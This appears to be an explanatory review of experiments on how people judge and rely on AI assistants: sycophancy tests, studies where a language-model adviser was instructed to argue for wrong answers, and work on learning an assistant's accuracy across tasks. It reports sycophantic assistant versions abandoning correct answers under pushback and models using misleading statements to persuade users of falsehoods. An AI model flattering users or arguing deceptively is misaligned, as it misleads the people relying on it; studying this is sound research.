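| Version | Accuracy, neutral questions | Accuracy, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

The two columns use different questions, so only the differences between versions are meaningful. The versions were equally accurate until someone pushed back.

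Two hundred people then each discussed three topics (content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one version of the assistant and afterwards rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version scored 0.7–0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and about 0.5–0.6 lower for satisfaction. Its average for trust was 3.73, significantly below the ordinary version's 4.26. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

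The version that was most accurate under pressure was therefore the least popular, but this doesn't show that people misjudged its accuracy, because they never estimated it. The topics were matters of opinion, so people had little chance to see any version abandon a correct answer, and each person used only one version, so they couldn't compare them. Lu and Yin had found that people think a model is more accurate when it agrees with them, and the same tendency may have lowered trust in the objective version. But its instructions could also have made it sound colder, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of tone and agreement.

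In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. People who received objective feedback added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for people who used the mildly sycophantic version, but the additions did not detectably change the grades. For a task this simple, users could not have told the versions apart by their results.

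## Learning a conversational assistant's track record

People who repeatedly use the same assistant could judge it by its track record. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn this record over a few conversations and adjust how much they rely on the assistant to match.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether a bath filled to the brim would overflow when a block of ice floating in it melted. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

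Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was a language model except in part of the fourth experiment. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

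| Experiment | Right answers shown? | Participant's view of the fifth question | Switched, adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Switched, right 2 out of 4 | Switched, right 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure, and correct | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure, and correct | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | Sure | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
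| 4, human adviser | Yes | Sure | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

### With and without feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after every conversation. They switched significantly more often for an assistant that had always been right than for one that had always been wrong. The switching rate for an assistant that had been right half the time fell in between and did not differ clearly from either.

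The always-wrong assistant still persuaded 61% of its users, which looks far too high. Participants could have benefited from doing the opposite of what it advised, as with the 30% accurate monitor in the glass-factory experiments, so its disagreement should have made them more confident in their own answers.

Strong expectations could explain part of this. Suppose someone starts out believing that AI assistants are right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen eight right answers out of ten. After four wrong answers in a row, they should expect the assistant to be right 8 / 14 = 57% of the time. If they were only guessing at the fifth question, it would still make sense to switch to the assistant's answer.

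The second experiment used the same materials with 128 other students but didn't show them the right answers. The assistant's record now made almost no difference to how much they relied on it, and reliance was about as high as it had been for the always-right assistant in the first experiment. People relied on the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they learned that it had been wrong. This surprised Jones and colleagues, who had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it once it had proved itself.

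The researchers ran these experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed in something besides feedback. For the third experiment, they therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the final test harder for the assistant. On the fifth question, it now had to talk each student out of the correct answer that the student had been most confident about (95% on average).

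The result was the same. With feedback, 67% of people switched when the assistant had always been right, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, a slightly larger share switched with the always-wrong assistant, but the difference was not significant. With only 97 people in these two groups, the experiment could have missed an advantage of about 10 points for the always-right assistant, but it is very unlikely to have missed one close to the 46 points found with feedback.

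An assistant with a good record can also mislead people. These students had reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer the first time the assistant was wrong.

Some students in the third experiment had no conversation with the assistant and saw only a line from it naming an answer as correct. These hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the assistant's record mattered in a similar way. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from an always-right assistant and 6% followed one from an always-wrong assistant. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Jones and colleagues therefore think that people may have learned the assistant's record much as they would learn the record of any other signal, rather than developing a special kind of trust through conversation.

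### What participants could notice by themselves

Students without feedback could still recognize some false claims. In the first two experiments, the first four conversations covered questions on which students felt very sure of their answers. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, it changed students' minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the fifth question, where students felt unsure, true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

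Confidence seems to explain the difference. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser's advantage from being right was about 1 percentage point when people had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident. Almost all of the increase came from people who were right to begin with. They became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose, while people who were confidently wrong remained fairly easy to correct.

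The right answer had no such advantage with one-line hints, so people must have noticed something in the arguments themselves. The models used calculations and general scientific principles more often when they argued for the right answer, and more often acknowledged the user's point of view before contradicting it when they argued for the wrong one.

The assistant sometimes gave up arguing for its assigned answer. One question was when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Concessions were rare on most other questions, but they account for a little of the advantage that true claims had over false ones. Without the conversations that included a concession, the overall gap shrank from 10 points to 8 and was no longer quite significant.

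People who resisted false claims did not come to distrust the assistant that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

A simpler reason, judging from the results, is that participants had noticed few of the assistant's mistakes. In the second experiment, the always-wrong assistant agreed with two of each student's confident mistakes, which gave the student no reason for doubt. It argued against two correct answers and persuaded the student 53% of the time. If students kept their answers whenever the assistant agreed with them, they shared its final view on about 3.1 of the 4 questions. The always-right assistant persuaded students in 83% of its disagreements, so under the same assumption they shared its view on about 3.7 of the 4.

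By this calculation, the two assistants would have seemed right 77% and 92% of the time. A 100-percentage-point difference in observed accuracy would have shrunk to a 15-point difference in perceived accuracy, which would be easy to miss in four conversations.

Knowledge of the subject did not clearly help. Students who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were more accurate on the initial questions in those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

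### Rated accuracy and reliance

At the end, participants rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, from 1 ("rarely") to 7 ("very often"):

| Students' ratings of how often the assistant was wrong | Right 4 out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (experiment 1) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback (experiment 2) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, people thus noticed something about the assistant's accuracy, but this did not show in how much they relied on it. But they rated an assistant that had been wrong twice the same as one that had been wrong four times. The sliders also started at 4, and participants had to move them before continuing, so an average of 4.0 may partly mean that people had no firm opinion.

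The third experiment gives this finding little support. Among students without feedback, ratings of how often the assistant had been wrong did not differ significantly between the always-right and always-wrong versions. Those who had conversations rated the always-wrong version as less persuasive and more likely to have been told to mislead them, so they may have sensed that something was wrong with it. No one has yet reliably shown that people without feedback can rate how often a conversational assistant is wrong.

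People's judgement of an assistant and their reliance on it also differed when they had feedback. In the first experiment, students who had used the always-wrong assistant rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it on the fifth question. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they gave the rating after seeing the right answer to that question, which they hadn't seen when they decided whether to switch. They had also felt unsure about the question, and people with no good answer of their own may follow an adviser they don't trust.

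Even students who knew that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong assistant had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The distinction matters because an assistant that makes honest errors on hard questions may still be fine to use on easy ones, while one instructed to mislead is unsafe for both.

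### AI and human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and paired some of them with each other. One person in each pair played the adviser and received the same instructions as the language model, which was now GPT-5. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and argued for the right answer to the fifth question about half the time.

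The AI adviser's record had a large effect on how much people relied on it, but the human adviser's record did not. People still noticed both records. Asked how often the AI was wrong, they rated it 2.4 out of 7 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had been right half the time. Their ratings of the human differed almost as much (2.8 and 4.0). The human adviser's record is the clearest case in the four experiments of people noticing a record and not using it.

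Bad explanations may have kept the human advisers from getting credit for their good record. They often had to defend an answer they did not understand, and 48% of the time it was not the answer they themselves had given. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. GPT-5 did so in about 5%. People may also think that a machine's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour better than a person's does. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities, and it doesn't show how people would treat a human expert.

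In the first conversation, the AI adviser changed people's minds 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. After four correct conversations the figure was 90%, which is not a significant increase. But this comparison was less fair because the AI had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last ones. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer starting point, the figure rose from 74% to 90% after a good record. That analysis was exploratory, and its result depended on the comparison chosen. A good record may therefore have increased reliance somewhat, though less clearly than a poor one reduced it.

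### Why earlier research found more learning

The results without feedback contrast with earlier research on human advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) both found that people could learn an adviser's quality without seeing the right answers.

Jones and colleagues point to the kind of advice people received. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants guessed the year of a historical event, and advisers gave a year and a range. Someone who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed will still recognise 1450 as a bad guess, and an adviser who gives a range of a thousand years is clearly unsure. When the advice is a choice between two options, people have much less to judge it by. A conversational assistant can also explain away an answer that looks implausible.

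The second reason is that Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement uninformative. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisers this way helps people recognise good ones if their own confident answers are usually right. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students had been wrong on two of the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with them on two, whatever its record. As the agreement formula implies, agreement gives no information about a model's accuracy when the user is right half the time.

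This removes a clue that people often have, which is whether the assistant agrees with their own answers. The questions were also unusually misleading, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On subjects where people's confident answers are mostly right, an assistant that was always wrong would contradict most of those answers, and people would probably notice. The experiments therefore show how well people judge an assistant when they can't use agreement as a clue, and everyday users may do better on subjects they know something about.

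### How far the results apply

The finding that people don't learn an assistant's record without feedback comes only from psychology students at one US university, whose average age was about 21. The fourth experiment had older and more varied participants, but all of them saw the right answers. None of the participants earned money for being right, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about a real decision.

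The conversations were also few and short, averaging 1.2 minutes and about six messages in the first experiment. Over months of use, people would also get indirect feedback, for example when a piece of code fails to run. Jones and colleagues tested only the two extremes, giving people either a definitive answer or no feedback.

An assistant instructed to argue for false answers may defend them more skilfully than one that makes ordinary mistakes, because it has to keep up the argument when a user pushes back. But Jones and colleagues note that an assistant might be more persuasive when its errors are unintentional, and it is unclear which effect is larger. The experiments also compared only records of 0%, 50% and 100%, so they seem to provide little evidence about assistants with realistic records, such as 80% and 95%.

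The experiments without feedback used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. A newer model might give users fewer clues. On the questions that all four experiments shared, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. It also flattered users much less, but used misleading statements more when it argued for a falsehood.

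### From one subject to another

A user who has learned how accurate an assistant is on one subject might assume it is equally accurate on others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how people's expectations of an AI are related across subjects.

Researchers asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either "an AI system" or another person. Two-thirds then saw the real scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so any difference in the estimates had to come from participants' beliefs about AI.

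Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, compared with 0.8 points for another person. These estimates reflect only their prior assumptions about the AI or the other person.

Participants who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, their estimates were still about 0.6 points higher for the more accurate AI systems than for equally accurate people. The less accurate AI systems scored about 3 points lower than the participants, yet after 16 rounds of feedback participants still predicted similar scores for both. They were also too pessimistic about how they compared with the AI, since seeing their own scores did little to correct their self-estimates.

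To analyse the estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how able a student is from how hard a test is. In its basic form,

θ = a − d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Here a is the student's ability, d is the difficulty of the questions and p is the chance of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, p is 27%. A further step turns p into a score out of 12, with some random variation. Neither a nor d can be observed directly, so the method estimates them by finding the values that best explain many scores.

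Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores that people predicted. Here, a is how able a participant thinks the AI is, and d is how hard the participant thinks the questions are for it. They could then test whether the equation fits the predictions better if each participant has a single a or a separate one for each topic.

The version with separate abilities fit better than the version with one ability, so people did learn something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but the fit improved only slightly. The researchers tested both versions on each participant's last four predictions, which they had held back. Guessing at random among the 13 possible scores would give each prediction a probability of 8%. The version with one ability typically gave it about 16%, and the version with separate abilities about 18%.

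People who thought the AI was good at one topic tended to think it was good at the others, much more so than when they judged another person. But actual performance was about as closely linked across topics for the AI systems as it was for people.

This led to mistakes. After the first round of feedback on the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, even mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. In the fourth round, their estimates still varied much less across topics than the systems' actual scores did.

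When participants thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to do worse on it too, but their predictions for the AI changed little. This doesn't quite fit Raux and Dreyfuss's account of AI failures, since people who judged the AI by how hard the questions were for humans should have lowered their estimates for it as well. However, people's own scores are only a rough guide to what they think is hard for humans in general.

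This study used question-answering models from before 2023, and participants saw only their scores. People who have since used chatbots for many tasks may have a better idea of where such systems are strong and weak.

### From one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed people's beliefs as they used the same simulated assistant for different tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when the 240 participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, 60% when they planned one-day trips and 90% when they answered questions about pictures.

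Each task had ten trials, and participants did the tasks in random order. In each trial they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw both the right answer and the assistant's. Before each task and after each trial, they estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

People who thought more highly of the assistant at the end of one task expected more of it at the start of the next. A final estimate 10 points higher was associated with a first estimate 3 points higher in the new task. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next.

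Part of that link exists because some people are more optimistic about AI than others and give higher estimates in every task. People who were more inclined to trust automation started each task with higher expectations. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the link almost disappeared. A 10-point difference then predicted a difference of only 0.4 points, which was not significant. But that comparison probably understates carry-over, because it has only two observations per person and the estimates within a task depend on each other.

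The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence, because it depended on the random task order and not on the participant's temperament. For every 10 points more accurate the assistant had been on the previous task, people's first estimate on the next one was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who came from the 90% task would start about 5 points higher than someone who came from the 30% task. People seem to carry beliefs over, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The tasks themselves may also have contributed to this difference, since the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures.

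Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because the accuracy levels on the three tasks were unrelated. But participants could not have known this. If assistants that do well on one task tend to do well on others, someone who has just watched an assistant fail seven times out of ten has reason to expect less of it on the next task.

### Slow learning within a task

The same experiment measured how quickly people revised their estimates when they saw the assistant succeed or fail. An ideal reasoner treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers, n₀, and gives each new answer its share of the weight:

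change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100% if the assistant was right and 0% if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the first answer is wrong, the belief should change by (0 − 70) / (9 + 1) = −7 points, to 63%. If it is right, the belief should rise by 3 points, to 73%.

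Biswas and colleagues calculated n₀ for each person and task from two questions they had asked beforehand: what the participant would believe after one right answer, and what they would believe after one wrong one. In this example, someone who answered 73% and 63% would have an n₀ of 9.

Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as this rule implies. The estimate of the person in the example would typically have dropped to between 66% and 67% after a wrong answer. The benchmark came from participants' own predictions, so they seem to have learned more slowly than they had expected to.

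The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Many people's hypothetical answers made no sense, such as expecting the assistant to be worse after a right answer. The strictest analysis therefore kept only about half as many updates as the most inclusive one, although both gave similar results. Careless answers that passed the checks would make people's updates look less closely related to the ideal ones than they were.

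Even an ideal reasoner would take a while to give up a firm belief. Someone who started at 70% with an n₀ of 9 and then saw ten answers, three of them right, should end up at 49%, which is 19 points above the assistant's observed accuracy. A person who learned at half that speed would be even further off, and these participants had seen the right answer every time.

In this experiment, people's estimates affected whether they let the assistant answer. The odds that someone would let it answer were about 20% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found a gap between ratings and reliance. One difference is that participants here chose before seeing the assistant's answer, so they could judge it only by its record, whereas in a conversation a persuasive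 argument can outweigh a poor record.

### From one answer to another

People also generalise from single answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes where else people think it will succeed. They collected about 19,000 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks from two standard tests of language models.

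The judgements were consistent enough that the researchers could predict them from the text of the questions. These judgements matter because people use a model where they expect it to do well. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people see a few of a model's answers and decide to trust it with 50 of 100 questions:

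| | Right on the 50 questions people give it | Right on the other 50 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, fails where people expect | 45 | 25 | 70% |
| Stronger model, fails anywhere | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The stronger model is more accurate overall, but its users see ten wrong answers while the weaker model's users see five. The problem is worse when mistakes do a lot of harm. For example, if each mistake does as much harm as nine right answers do good, the weaker model does equal amounts of good and harm on the questions people give it, while the stronger one does more harm than good.

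Users of the stronger model could know its overall accuracy exactly and still be worse off, because they would not know which questions to avoid asking it. Models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes on such tests, which would reduce the harm but would not by itself make the remaining mistakes easier to predict.
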